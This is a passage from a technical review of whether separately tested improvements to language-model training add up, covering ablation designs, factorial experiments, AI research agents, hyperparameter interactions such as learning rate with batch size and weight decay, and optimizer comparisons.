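Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used three of these designs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a project that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It produced ScaleRL, a reinforcement learning recipe they developed on an 8-billion-parameter model. They measured the share of 1,000 held-out math problems that the model solved, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the growth of that share with training compute. Each recipe's curve has a ceiling, which is the pass rate the recipe would eventually approach, and an efficiency exponent, which describes how steeply the curve climbs.

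The team started with sequential acceptance, adopting a streaming setup as the new baseline after it beat the standard alternating setup. In the streaming setup, the model keeps writing answers while training updates it. The team then tested six other kinds of change separately against that baseline, limiting each run to 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some variants became unstable in longer runs. Finally, they combined the best options and ran leave-one-out tests on seven of the choices. Each of these runs took 16,000 GPU-hours, or more than eight days on 80 GPUs.

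The separate tests and the leave-one-out tests gave different results for numerical precision. In this kind of training, one program generates the answers and another updates the model, and rounding differences cause the two to assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The training objective uses the ratio of those probabilities, so the mismatch distorts learning. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision reduces the mismatch. Adding this fix to the baseline raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing it from the full recipe made little difference.

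The choice of loss function, the formula that training optimizes, followed the same pattern. On the baseline, switching from the popular DAPO loss to the newer CISPO loss raised the ceiling substantially. In the full recipe, switching back to DAPO left the ceiling about the same and mainly reduced efficiency, lowering the exponent from 2.01 to 1.77.

The precision fix raised the ceiling by 0.09 alone but by roughly nothing when combined with the rest of the recipe, so the interaction between them is about −0.09. Seed noise probably doesn't explain this. Three runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within 0.015 of their center, and the team used a margin of error of 0.02 for one ceiling. An interaction involves four ceilings, so its margin would be about 0.04. However, the baseline runs were shorter and less stable than ScaleRL's, so their fitted ceilings are less certain than this calculation assumes.

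A plausible explanation is that the precision fix and CISPO protect against the same weakness. Khatri and colleagues note that the fix greatly helps DAPO-style losses by reducing numerical instability. If CISPO is less sensitive to that instability, each change would look unnecessary while the other was in place. An engineer who dropped both because of the leave-one-out results could then lose much of the gain. Checking this requires a model with neither change, which a leave-one-out design never includes. Removing every pair of the seven choices would take 21 more runs and 336,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the whole project.

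The team kept both changes, arguing that a component that looks redundant in one setup can be decisive in another. When they tested the precision fix again on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, the full recipe did perform better with the fix than without it.

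## Do separately tested improvements add up?

Separately tested improvements to language models mostly add up, although combining them often yields less than the sum of their individual gains. This evidence comes from fairly small models and covers how well they predict text or how quickly they learn to, not how they behave toward users.

### Five changes in one small model

The most direct test is the factorial experiment in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, which switches five published improvements on and off in a model with about 51.5 million parameters. The model is tiny by current standards, which kept the experiment affordable. It covered 16 of the 32 possible combinations with two random seeds each, for a total of 32 training runs of about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) each.

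The outcome is the loss on unseen text, which measures in nats how badly the model predicts the next token. A drop of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% more probability on average. The table shows each change's average effect on the loss across the 16 combinations, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Change | What it does | Average effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Adds many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token | −0.098 |
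| Muon | Uses a different optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter updates | −0.051 |
| Hybrid | Replaces six of the eight attention layers, which compare each token with earlier ones, with layers that keep a running summary | −0.037 |
| Extra normalization | Rescales the output of each layer as well as its input | −0.019 |
| Attention gate | Lets the model turn down the output of its attention layers | +0.002 |

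The first four changes help, but the gate's average effect is within the study's margin of error of 0.0043 nats. Some of the changes alter more than one thing at once. For example, adding the experts also triples the total number of parameters, so the gain may partly come from a bigger model.

With one seed, the seed noise could only be estimated from the spread of the effects themselves, which gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 nats. Repeating the runs showed that it was 0.0036 nats. Under the first estimate, the benefit of extra normalization and all of the interactions would have looked like noise.

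### Six interactions

The study also reports a contrast for each pair of changes. For Muon and the hybrid, this is the mean loss when both are on or both are off, minus the mean loss when only one is on. In the notation used earlier, with $Y$ now standing for loss, it equals half the interaction:

$$\frac{Y_{11} + Y_{00}}{2} - \frac{Y_{10} + Y_{01}}{2} = \frac{I}{2}$$

A contrast of 0.012 therefore corresponds to an interaction of 0.024. Six of the ten pairs have contrasts beyond the margin of error. Lower loss is better, so a positive interaction means two improvements partly cancel, and a negative one means they reinforce each other.

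| Pair | Contrast | Interaction | Aliased with the interaction among |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon and hybrid | +0.0122 | +0.024 | Gate, normalization, experts |
| Gate and Muon | +0.0116 | +0.023 | Normalization, experts, hybrid |
| Normalization and experts | −0.0111 | −0.022 | Gate, Muon, hybrid |
| Muon and experts | −0.0092 | −0.018 | Gate, normalization, hybrid |
| Gate and experts | −0.0068 | −0.014 | Muon, normalization, hybrid |
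| Gate and normalization | −0.0052 | −0.010 | Muon, experts, hybrid |

The study concludes that the gains mostly combine. Its largest contrast is about 0.017 nats including the margin of error, below the 0.02 it had set as a practical bound. But the interaction behind that contrast is 0.024, more than the average gain from extra normalization. At face value, the hybrid lowers the loss by 0.049 nats without Muon and by 0.024 with it, while extra normalization helps more with the experts (0.031) than without them (0.008). Interactions of this size hardly affect the decision to use experts, but they could easily change which of two modest refinements looks better.

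Because of aliasing, some or all of each contrast in the table might come from the three-way interaction in the last column. For the four pairs with contrasts near zero, two large interactions with opposite signs could be canceling each other out. Only training the other 16 combinations would separate the two interactions in each contrast.

### The attention gate

When the gate was the only change to the baseline, it lowered the loss by 0.019 nats, about as much as extra normalization did on average. An engineer testing one change at a time would probably have kept it. Across the 16 combinations, though, its average effect on the loss was +0.0018, which is indistinguishable from zero.

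Every selected combination contains an odd number of changes, so no two differ only in the gate, and the model with everything except the gate was never trained. The study therefore doesn't show which of the other changes removes the gate's benefit, or that the gate is useless in the full recipe.

The pairwise interactions in the table don't explain the result either. The gate cancels with Muon but reinforces the experts and normalization, and these interactions roughly balance out. Based only on the average effects and pairwise contrasts from the first seed, adding the gate alone should raise the baseline's loss by 0.001 nats, but it lowered the loss by 0.019. The gap of 0.020 is about four times its standard error, so it probably reflects interactions among three or more changes. The pairwise contrasts measure pure two-way interactions only if these higher-order interactions are negligible.

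The same numbers allow a more direct test of whether standalone effects add up. The first seed's contrasts determine the differences in loss among all 16 models, and the gate's standalone effect then gives the baseline's loss relative to theirs. The study doesn't report this calculation, but its figures imply the following standalone effects.

| Change | Standalone effect, first seed (nats) |
|---|---|
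| Experts | −0.088 |
| Muon | −0.082 |
| Hybrid | −0.075 |
| Extra normalization | −0.024 |
| Attention gate | −0.019 |
| Sum of the five | −0.288 |
| All five together | −0.219 |

The combined model gets about three-quarters of the gain that the separate tests predict. The shortfall is 0.070 nats, with a margin of error of roughly 0.035 if the runs vary independently. This estimate depends heavily on a single baseline run, because an unlucky baseline would make all five changes look better than they are. But the repeated runs agreed so closely that bad luck large enough to explain the shortfall would be surprising. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a shortfall in the same direction, with the combined improvements falling well short of the product of their separate gains.

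The average effects sum to −0.203, close to the joint effect, so "mostly combine" describes them fairly. But developers who test each change on the old baseline measure the standalone effects instead, whose sum in this case overstates the joint gain by about a third.

### An agent that keeps what works

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy set an AI agent to improve the training code of a small language model (Karpathy, 2026, *autoresearch*). The agent edits a single file, trains a model for five minutes, and checks how well the model predicts unseen text. It keeps the edit if the score improves, discards it otherwise, and starts again.

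The agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and kept about 20 changes. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (Schmid, 2026) reports that all of these changes carried over from the 12-layer model used for the search to a 24-layer one. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Many of the changes corrected oversights in different parts of the code, such as a missing scaling factor in attention and poorly chosen optimizer settings, so they plausibly didn't interfere with each other.

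Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026), a newsletter summary of Karpathy's announcement, calls the changes "additive", which seems to mean that each one still helped when added to the others. This is weaker than additivity in the sense used so far. Nobody appears to have published the effect of each of the 20 changes on its own, so there is no sum to compare with the 11% speedup.

The search method also favors changes that combine well. Kahn (2026) notes in *The Karpathy Loop* that a single agent improved the code along a single path, accepting changes sequentially. If the agent has already kept A, its test of B measures B's effect with A present ($Y_{11} - Y_{10}$), not B's effect on the original code ($Y_{01} - Y_{00}$). The agent will discard B if it duplicates A's benefit, even if B works well on the original code, and keep B if it helps only when A is present. The roughly 680 discarded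 experiments may include many changes that were good alone but didn't combine well. The list of 20 accepted changes is therefore weak evidence of how often two randomly chosen improvements interact.

Changes can also pass the filter by chance. A change with no real effect has about an even chance of slightly improving a noisy score, so many such changes could pass in 700 attempts. The speedup on the larger model is stronger evidence that the set as a whole works, because the agent didn't select the changes on that model, but it doesn't show that all 20 contribute.

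Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), a larger project with the same kind of agent, did check for this. In about 10,000 runs, two coding agents tried to reduce the number of training steps that a 124-million-parameter model needs to reach a target loss. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. The agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When the team had them run leave-one-out tests on the best recipe and retune some settings, they found components that were "actually hurting" and improved their record by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human one.

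These components may have helped when the agent added them and become harmful as the rest of the recipe changed, which would be the sign reversal described earlier. Or they may never have helped and been included by luck. Prime Intellect doesn't report the tests that would distinguish these explanations, but its team concluded that the agents lack a good mental model of how components interact.

Agents with more hardware can test combinations of changes. SkyPilot gave an autoresearch agent 16 GPUs and reports that the agent switched from testing one idea at a time to running grids of 10 to 13 experiments at once, which the company says catches interactions a sequential search would miss. SkyPilot makes software for running jobs across clouds, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its main example varies only one factor, model width, so it can't show an interaction.

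Its more convincing example was unplanned. Lowering the learning rate to 3% of its peak by the end of training sometimes beat lowering it to 5% on one type of GPU, but consistently did worse on a faster type. The faster GPUs completed about 9% more training steps in the same five minutes, and the likely explanation is that longer training benefits from a higher learning rate near the end. The best setting depended on the hardware only because the experiment fixed the time instead of the number of steps. In the project's instructions, Karpathy accepts this limitation and warns that results from different machines aren't comparable.

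### Improvements that fail to transfer

A change that works in one developer's pipeline may do nothing in another's. That is also an interaction, between the change and everything else that differs between the two pipelines.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung et al., 2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. The tests used one codebase and a model with 223 million parameters. Most of the changes didn't help. Those that did were mostly small adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes developed in that same codebase.

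The last group suggests that an improvement can depend on many unnoticed choices in a codebase. The team considered several other explanations. Faulty reimplementation seems unlikely, because they contacted the creators of 12 techniques and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. Poor tuning is harder to rule out. The team tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, and reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary transformer had reached 2.182 without such tuning.

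A failure to transfer doesn't prove an interaction, because the original gain may have come from a lucky seed or a badly tuned baseline. Showing an interaction requires all four models. The results from Narang and colleagues include one such set, for RMS norm, a simpler form of normalization, and Rezero, a technique that starts each layer's contribution at zero.

| Final loss | Standard normalization | RMS norm |
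|---|---|---|
| Without Rezero | 1.838 | 1.821 |
| With Rezero | 1.858 | 1.875 |

RMS norm lowered the loss by 0.017 without Rezero and raised it by 0.017 with Rezero, an interaction of 0.034. These were single runs, and the Rezero models also used a different optimizer. In shorter runs, repeated five times, RMS norm lowered the loss in both cases, by 0.015 without Rezero and 0.002 with it. That interaction of 0.013 is only about twice its standard error, so the change from lowering the loss to raising it in the single runs might be noise.

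*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models. They trained a baseline and 19 modified versions with 1.2 billion parameters, using the same data and settings, and compared average scores on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Six versions beat the baseline by more than twice the seed noise. But with 19 comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual threshold is about 62%, and after correcting for this, only two improvements remained significant.

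One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed at 3 billion parameters. Training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three seeds, although the baseline trained normally. This is probably because HybridNorm becomes unstable in deeper networks, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. A gentler learning rate might have prevented this, so the failure may depend on the rest of the recipe as well as on model size.

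The other results are more encouraging for developers who test ideas on small models first. All seven promising versions that finished training at the larger size still beat the baseline. But their ranking changed a lot, and the best of the seven at 1.2 billion parameters came sixth at 3 billion. It seems a small model can often show whether a change helps, but not how much.

The study also trained models with two of its changes, separately and together. QK-Norm rescales the vectors that attention compares, and Selective Attention lets the model mask out distracting tokens. The table gives the gains over the baseline in percentage points.

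| Model size | QK-Norm | Selective Attention | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 3 billion | 1.39 | 1.07 | 2.46 | 1.18 |

At both sizes, the combination did worse than QK-Norm alone. The interaction at 1.2 billion parameters is about −0.75 points, roughly twice its standard error. At 3 billion it is about −1.3 points, but most of those models had only one seed, so the noise is unknown. The paper also describes the masking step differently for the separate and combined versions, so the combination may not consist of exactly the same two changes. Even so, an engineer who added the separate gains would have overestimated the result at both sizes.

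### Loss and behavior

Most of these experiments measure loss or training speed, but loss can be a poor guide to what a model does. Among the versions tested by Narang and colleagues, those with lower loss tended to do better after fine-tuning. The rank correlation was 0.87 for a set of language-understanding tasks, but only 0.69 for answering factual questions from memory. Zhao and colleagues found much larger discrepancies.

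| Model | Loss | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | 32.2% |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1% |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 42.2% |

Sigmoid Attention has a slightly lower loss than SSMax but scores 10 points worse. SSMax and AttnRes have nearly the same score, even though their losses are 3% and 13% above the baseline, respectively. Sigmoid Attention and SSMax both change how attention distributes its weight over earlier tokens, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that this makes it hard for the model to focus on one word. Sigmoid Attention's score fell from 42% to almost zero on a test that asks for the last word of a passage, which often requires this kind of focus. Most of the next-token predictions that make up the loss don't require it, so losing this ability barely raises the average loss.

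Average loss can also hide changes in unsafe behavior. Suppose one token in a thousand belongs to the kind of reply a safety reviewer worries about. If the loss on those tokens fell by 4 nats, the model would be about 55 times as likely to produce each of them, but the overall loss would change by only 0.004 nats, which is within the margin of error of the five-change experiment. Two training changes could therefore interact strongly in their effect on dangerous replies while their effects on loss look additive.

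The test scores from Zhao and colleagues are closer to behavior than loss is, but they measure ability. A model can score well on reading comprehension and still flatter its users or give harmful advice. None of these experiments measured such behavior, and a model with 51.5 million parameters trained on only 300 million tokens could hardly hold the conversations needed to test for it.

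## Which hyperparameters interact, and why?

Hyperparameters interact most strongly when training depends on their product or ratio, not on each one separately. For example, learning rate and batch size together control how noisy training is, while learning rate and weight decay together control how long a model's weights retain old updates. Experiments confirm both relationships, but the theoretical formulas for them often predict the wrong strength.

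### Learning rate and batch size

At each training step, the optimizer estimates the gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, by averaging over a batch of $B$ examples. If one parameter's gradient has mean $g$ and standard deviation $s$ across examples, the batch average has mean $g$ and standard deviation $s/\sqrt{B}$, so larger batches give steadier estimates.

Plain gradient descent moves the parameter against this estimate, multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$. Processing $N$ examples takes $N/B$ steps. If $g$ stays roughly constant over that stretch, the size of the intended movement and the variance of the random movement are

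$$\frac{N}{B}\,\eta g = Ng\left(\frac{\eta}{B}\right), \qquad \frac{N}{B}\cdot\eta^2\frac{s^2}{B} = Ns^2\left(\frac{\eta}{B}\right)^2$$

Both depend only on the ratio $\eta/B$. An engineer who quadruples the batch size should therefore quadruple the learning rate as well.

Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. When noise dominates, that size is about $s/\sqrt{B}$, and the two quantities become

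$$\frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{\eta g}{s/\sqrt{B}} = \frac{Ng}{s}\left(\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{B}}\right), \qquad \frac{N}{B}\,\eta^2 = N\left(\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{B}}\right)^2$$

For adaptive gradient algorithms, the ratio to hold constant is $\eta/\sqrt{B}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $B$ is the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size calls for only twice the learning rate. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues proved a more general version of this square-root rule in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022). In their tests on small image classifiers, raising the batch size from 256 to 8,192 under the rule changed performance by at most 3%.

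The square-root rule, which scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, works less well for language models. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi et al., 2025) raised the batch size from 1 to 1,024 on a model with 30 million parameters. Under the rule, the learning rate should rise by a factor of 32, but a factor of about 3 worked better.

*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) tested 216 scaling rules for a language model and 648 for an image classifier, and no rule worked well for both. On the classifier, a square-root rule came within 0.006 nats of retuning every setting. On the language model, once batches reached a million tokens, the same rule did worse than leaving the settings unchanged.

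One explanation is that the right rule for scaling the learning rate with batch size differs between directions in parameter space. In directions where the loss is sharply curved relative to the noise, the best learning rate grows almost in proportion to the batch size, even with an Adam-like optimizer. A test of this explanation made the batches 16 times larger partway through training but kept small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions. Keeping those updates removed between 35% and 59.5% of the loss gap caused by the larger batches, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%.

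### Learning rate and weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, the update is

$$\theta_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta u_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the weight after step $t$, $\lambda$ is the weight-decay setting and $u_t$ is Adam's rescaled gradient. Substituting the same formula for $\theta_{t-1}$, then for $\theta_{t-2}$ and so on, gives

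$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\theta_0 - \eta\sum_{k=1}^{t}(1-\eta\lambda)^{t-k}u_k$$

The final weight is a sum of past updates, each shrunk by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ at every later step. After $n$ steps, a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\eta\lambda n}$ of an update remains. This fraction falls to about 37% after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, so $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is a natural measure of how long the weights retain an update. The idea comes from Wang and Aitchison's *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024).

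| Learning rate | Weight decay | Retention span (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 2,500 |

Doubling either setting alone halves the span from 10,000 steps to 5,000, and doubling both cuts it to 2,500. Adding the two separate effects would predict a span of zero, so the interaction is 2,500 steps. There is no interaction on a logarithmic scale, because each doubling lowers the logarithm of the span by the same amount whether or not the other setting is doubled.

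The effect on loss is harder to remove, because the span can be too long as well as too short. Suppose the span is ideal at baseline, and the loss rises by 0.01 nats times the square of the number of doublings or halvings away from it. Doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay then raises the loss by 0.01 nats, and doubling both raises it by 0.04. Halving the weight decay alone also raises the loss by 0.01, but if the learning rate has already doubled, it restores the ideal span and lowers the loss. This is the sign reversal described earlier, which no choice of scale can remove. Xin (2026) notes in *Tune the Baseline First* that good settings lie along a narrow diagonal when plotted by learning rate and weight decay.

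The two settings aren't fully interchangeable, however. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, look at the size of each update relative to the weights it changes. AdamW's updates are proportional to $\eta$. The weights grow until decay balances the updates, at a size proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$. The relative update is then

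$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}} = \sqrt{\eta\lambda}$$

so only the product matters once the weights reach this balance. Early in training, the weights still have roughly their initial size, and the learning rate matters by itself.

Batch size also enters here, because it determines how many steps a training run takes. With $D$ training examples there are $D/B$ steps, so the span as a fraction of the run is

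$$\tau = \frac{1/(\eta\lambda)}{D/B} = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

A span of 10,000 steps is 10% of a 100,000-step run. Doubling the batch size cuts the run to 50,000 steps, so the same span becomes 20% of it. Doubling the weight decay then halves the span to 5,000 steps, which is 10% of the shorter run.

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the best fraction stayed stable for batches of 63 to 2,016 sequences, so the best weight decay grew in proportion to the batch size. The paper recommends adjusting weight decay instead of the learning rate when the batch size changes, because training becomes unstable above a certain learning rate. The table shows some of its results for a 610-million-parameter model.

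| Batch size (sequences) | Loss with default settings | Learning rate retuned | Weight decay retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 504 | 2.573 | 2.571 | 2.570 |
| 2,016 | 2.649 | 2.625 | 2.637 |
| 4,032 | 2.755 | 2.754 | 2.733 |
| 8,064 | 2.923 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

Retuning weight decay gave the lower loss at six of the eight batch sizes tested. The best fraction also depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. It is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so it falls by about half when the number quadruples.

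### Adam's second-moment setting and batch size

Adam tracks the typical size of recent gradients with a running average of their squares, known as the second moment:

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, in which each step's contribution is multiplied by $\beta_2$ at every later step. With the common value of 0.95, a contribution halves after about 13.5 steps. Those steps cover about 6,900 sequences at a batch size of 512, but fewer than 14 at a batch size of one. An engineer who reduces the batch size without changing $\beta_2$ therefore makes Adam base its average on less data.

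Marek and colleagues propose keeping the half-life constant in tokens. If the batch size changes from $B$ to $B^*$, the new setting is

$$\beta_2^* = \beta_2^{\,B^*/B}$$

Adjusting a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 for a change in batch size from 512 sequences to one gives $0.95^{1/512} \approx 0.9999$. An earlier study had found that batches of 16 and 32 performed worse than batches of 128 and 256, but it kept $\beta_2$ fixed at 0.95, so it tested small batches in a pipeline tuned for large ones. When Marek and colleagues repeated that experiment with the adjusted $\beta_2$, the small batches did about as well as the large ones.

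### Learning rate and model width

A model's width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) states that a learning rate tuned at width 512 can make training diverge or slow markedly at width 2,048.

A unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of $C$ inputs, where $C$ grows with the width. Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, regardless of $C$. Because the updates are computed from the inputs, their effects on the sum tend to add up instead of canceling. The sum then shifts by an amount proportional to $\eta C$. Keeping that shift constant requires $\eta \propto 1/C$, so a model four times as wide should use a quarter of the learning rate.

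### Removing an interaction by redefining the settings

Engineers can sometimes remove an interaction by changing what a setting means. Decoupled weight decay is an early example. Before it, engineers usually added $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient, and Adam then divided the sum by $\sqrt{v}$. A weight with gradients ten times smaller than another's therefore decayed about ten times faster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this meant strong decay for some kinds of parameters and weak decay for others.

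Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter solved this by applying the decay outside Adam's division, which turned Adam into AdamW. Kosson and colleagues point out that Loshchilov and Hutter's original version multiplied the weights by $1-\lambda$, while the PyTorch library multiplies them by $1-\eta\lambda$. Doubling the learning rate halves the retention span in PyTorch but leaves it unchanged in the original version. Whether the learning rate and weight decay interact in their effect on the span therefore depends on the software.

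Width-aware parametrization, usually called μP, is meant to remove the interaction between learning rate and width. Engineers choose a base learning rate on a small model, and the code divides it by the ratio of the larger model's width to the small model's. If the theory is right, the best base rate is the same at every width, so engineers don't have to retune it on an expensive large model.

But in PyTorch's version of AdamW, dividing the learning rate by 16 also makes the retention span 16 times longer. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) found that with this kind of weight decay, the best learning rate for the smallest model wasn't the best for larger ones. The usual remedy is to also multiply $\lambda$ by 16, which keeps $\eta\lambda$ constant.

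Kosson and colleagues argue that learning rates transfer across model widths mainly because of this correction. μP is based on the assumption that updates align with a layer's inputs much more closely than the existing weights do, and that this difference grows with width. In their experiments, the difference vanished soon after training began, partly because each batch contained about a million tokens, far more than the model's width. After that, wide and narrow models needed the same relative update size, $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, which stays the same across widths if the product $\eta\lambda$ is held constant. They think μP helps mainly by keeping the first updates small, and in some experiments a gentler start to training had the same benefit.

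More recent work suggests that a constant product isn't enough either. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that the best learning rate still changes with width when larger models also train for longer, as they normally do. According to *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), published rules for weight decay also conflict. If a developer quadruples the data without changing the model, one rule divides the weight decay by 4, another divides it by 2, and a third keeps it the same.

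*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) controls the size of the weights separately from their direction. This kept the best learning rate nearly constant across network widths and depths, but only with a fixed batch size and training length. A redefinition usually seems to remove an interaction only under the conditions its designers had in mind.

Redefining hyperparameters also changes what it means to test one change at a time. If engineers try to change only the learning rate $\eta$ in a pipeline that holds $\eta\lambda$ constant, the code also changes the weight decay $\lambda$. The same test would measure something different in a pipeline that doesn't hold $\eta\lambda$ constant.

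### Optimizer rankings

A new optimizer can look better than AdamW simply because its developers tuned it more carefully. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Several earlier papers had claimed their optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that retuning only AdamW's learning rate in a widely used recipe could double its speed on a 100-million-parameter model. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

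Using the same settings for every optimizer didn't make the comparison fair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. Doubling the learning rate of another optimizer, Soap, from its best value erased its lead over Mars.

The rankings also changed with scale. Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues predicted that it would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Muon was the best optimizer with modest amounts of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times the standard amount for the model's size.

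In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute that the speedup over AdamW shrinks as models grow. When they used μP for the learning rate and made the weight decay inversely proportional to width, Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when they scaled the settings incorrectly. They also calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computation, so estimates of speed are very sensitive to tuning.

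Later work partly supports them. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a follow-up to the first study, again found that Muon with weight decay was only about 10% faster at 1.2 billion parameters. Replacing weight decay with direct control of the size of the weights raised the speedup to 20–30%. At least part of the apparent decline in Muon's advantage therefore came from its interaction with weight decay.

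The original study's tuning method may have missed some good settings. Wen and colleagues changed one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats. This method can miss improvements that require changing two hyperparameters together. For example, if doubling the learning rate and halving the weight decay would together lower the loss by 0.005 nats, but either change alone would raise it by 0.01, the search would reject both changes without testing them together.

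Better tuning won't make every ranking stable, though. Dang and colleagues retuned five optimizers separately at each batch size. Soap was best with batches of 128,000 to one million tokens, but at two million it fell to third, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo. Rankings can also depend on the tuning budget. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), the expected penalty for using one randomly chosen setting instead of searching for the best one was 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW. A developer who can do only a little tuning might reasonably prefer AdamW even where a perfectly tuned Muon would win.

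### Testing a new component with old settings

Engineers tuned the settings in most pipelines for the components already there, so a useful new component can look useless. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, Kron needed a weight decay of about 0.5 to beat AdamW, so an engineer who tried Kron with the conventional 0.1 would probably have rejected it.

Old settings can also make a new component look better than it is. Xin tested a schedule that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. With the same settings for both methods, the schedule beat constant weight decay by 0.035 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. After separate tuning, the gap was 0.0026, so over 90% of the apparent gain came from a badly tuned baseline. In a simpler version of the analysis, the share of the gain that remained after tuning grew with model size, from 10% to 21%. However, the largest model had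 only 15 million active parameters, and the two largest sizes had one seed each.

The same problem may affect the five-change experiment in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, which tuned the learning rate for each optimizer but not for each architecture. Some of the interactions it found might shrink with full retuning. But a developer who won't retune before release needs to know the effect at the settings that will ship, including any interaction that retuning would remove.

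A component can also look harmless at the old settings but have a large effect at new ones. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) tested whether weight decay changes the best learning rate and concluded that it doesn't. At the best rate, weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4%, but the results for one of the three architectures look very different at a learning rate three times higher.

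| Width | Change in loss from weight decay alone | From tripled learning rate alone | From both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | −0.007 | +0.106 | +0.602 | +0.503 |
| 1,024 | +0.012 | +0.381 | +0.071 | −0.322 |

At width 256, weight decay made the high learning rate much more damaging, while at width 1,024 it prevented most of the damage. These appear to be single runs, and training at high learning rates can be erratic, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. The runs also lasted only 2,000 steps, less than the retention span at the larger width. If that span were 10,000 steps, an update from the start would still have 82% of its original size at the end, so runs this short could easily miss the long-term effect of weight decay.

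For safety, the more worrying case is a data change that looks harmless because of the current settings. Suppose a model trains on some harmful documents 20,000 steps before training ends, and the retention span is 5,000 steps. Under the retention formula, only $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, of those updates remains in the final weights, and a reviewer might find no effect on the model's behavior. If another engineer later halves the weight decay, the span doubles and 13.5% remains, more than seven times as much. The formula doesn't predict how much behavior would change, since early updates also influence later ones, but a test at the old weight decay gives little assurance about the new one. Learning rate and batch size can also affect how much of its safety training a model keeps during fine-tuning.

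## Can a harmless code change alter what a model learns?

A code change that barely affects a finished model's answers can still ruin training. The best-documented case comes from reinforcement learning, where developers save time by using faster software to generate the model's answers.

### One model, two sets of probabilities

The rounding differences that the ScaleRL team had to correct arise because developers generate answers with a specialized inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute updates with separate software. Both programs load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round after each addition. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 1 that can be represented is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078.

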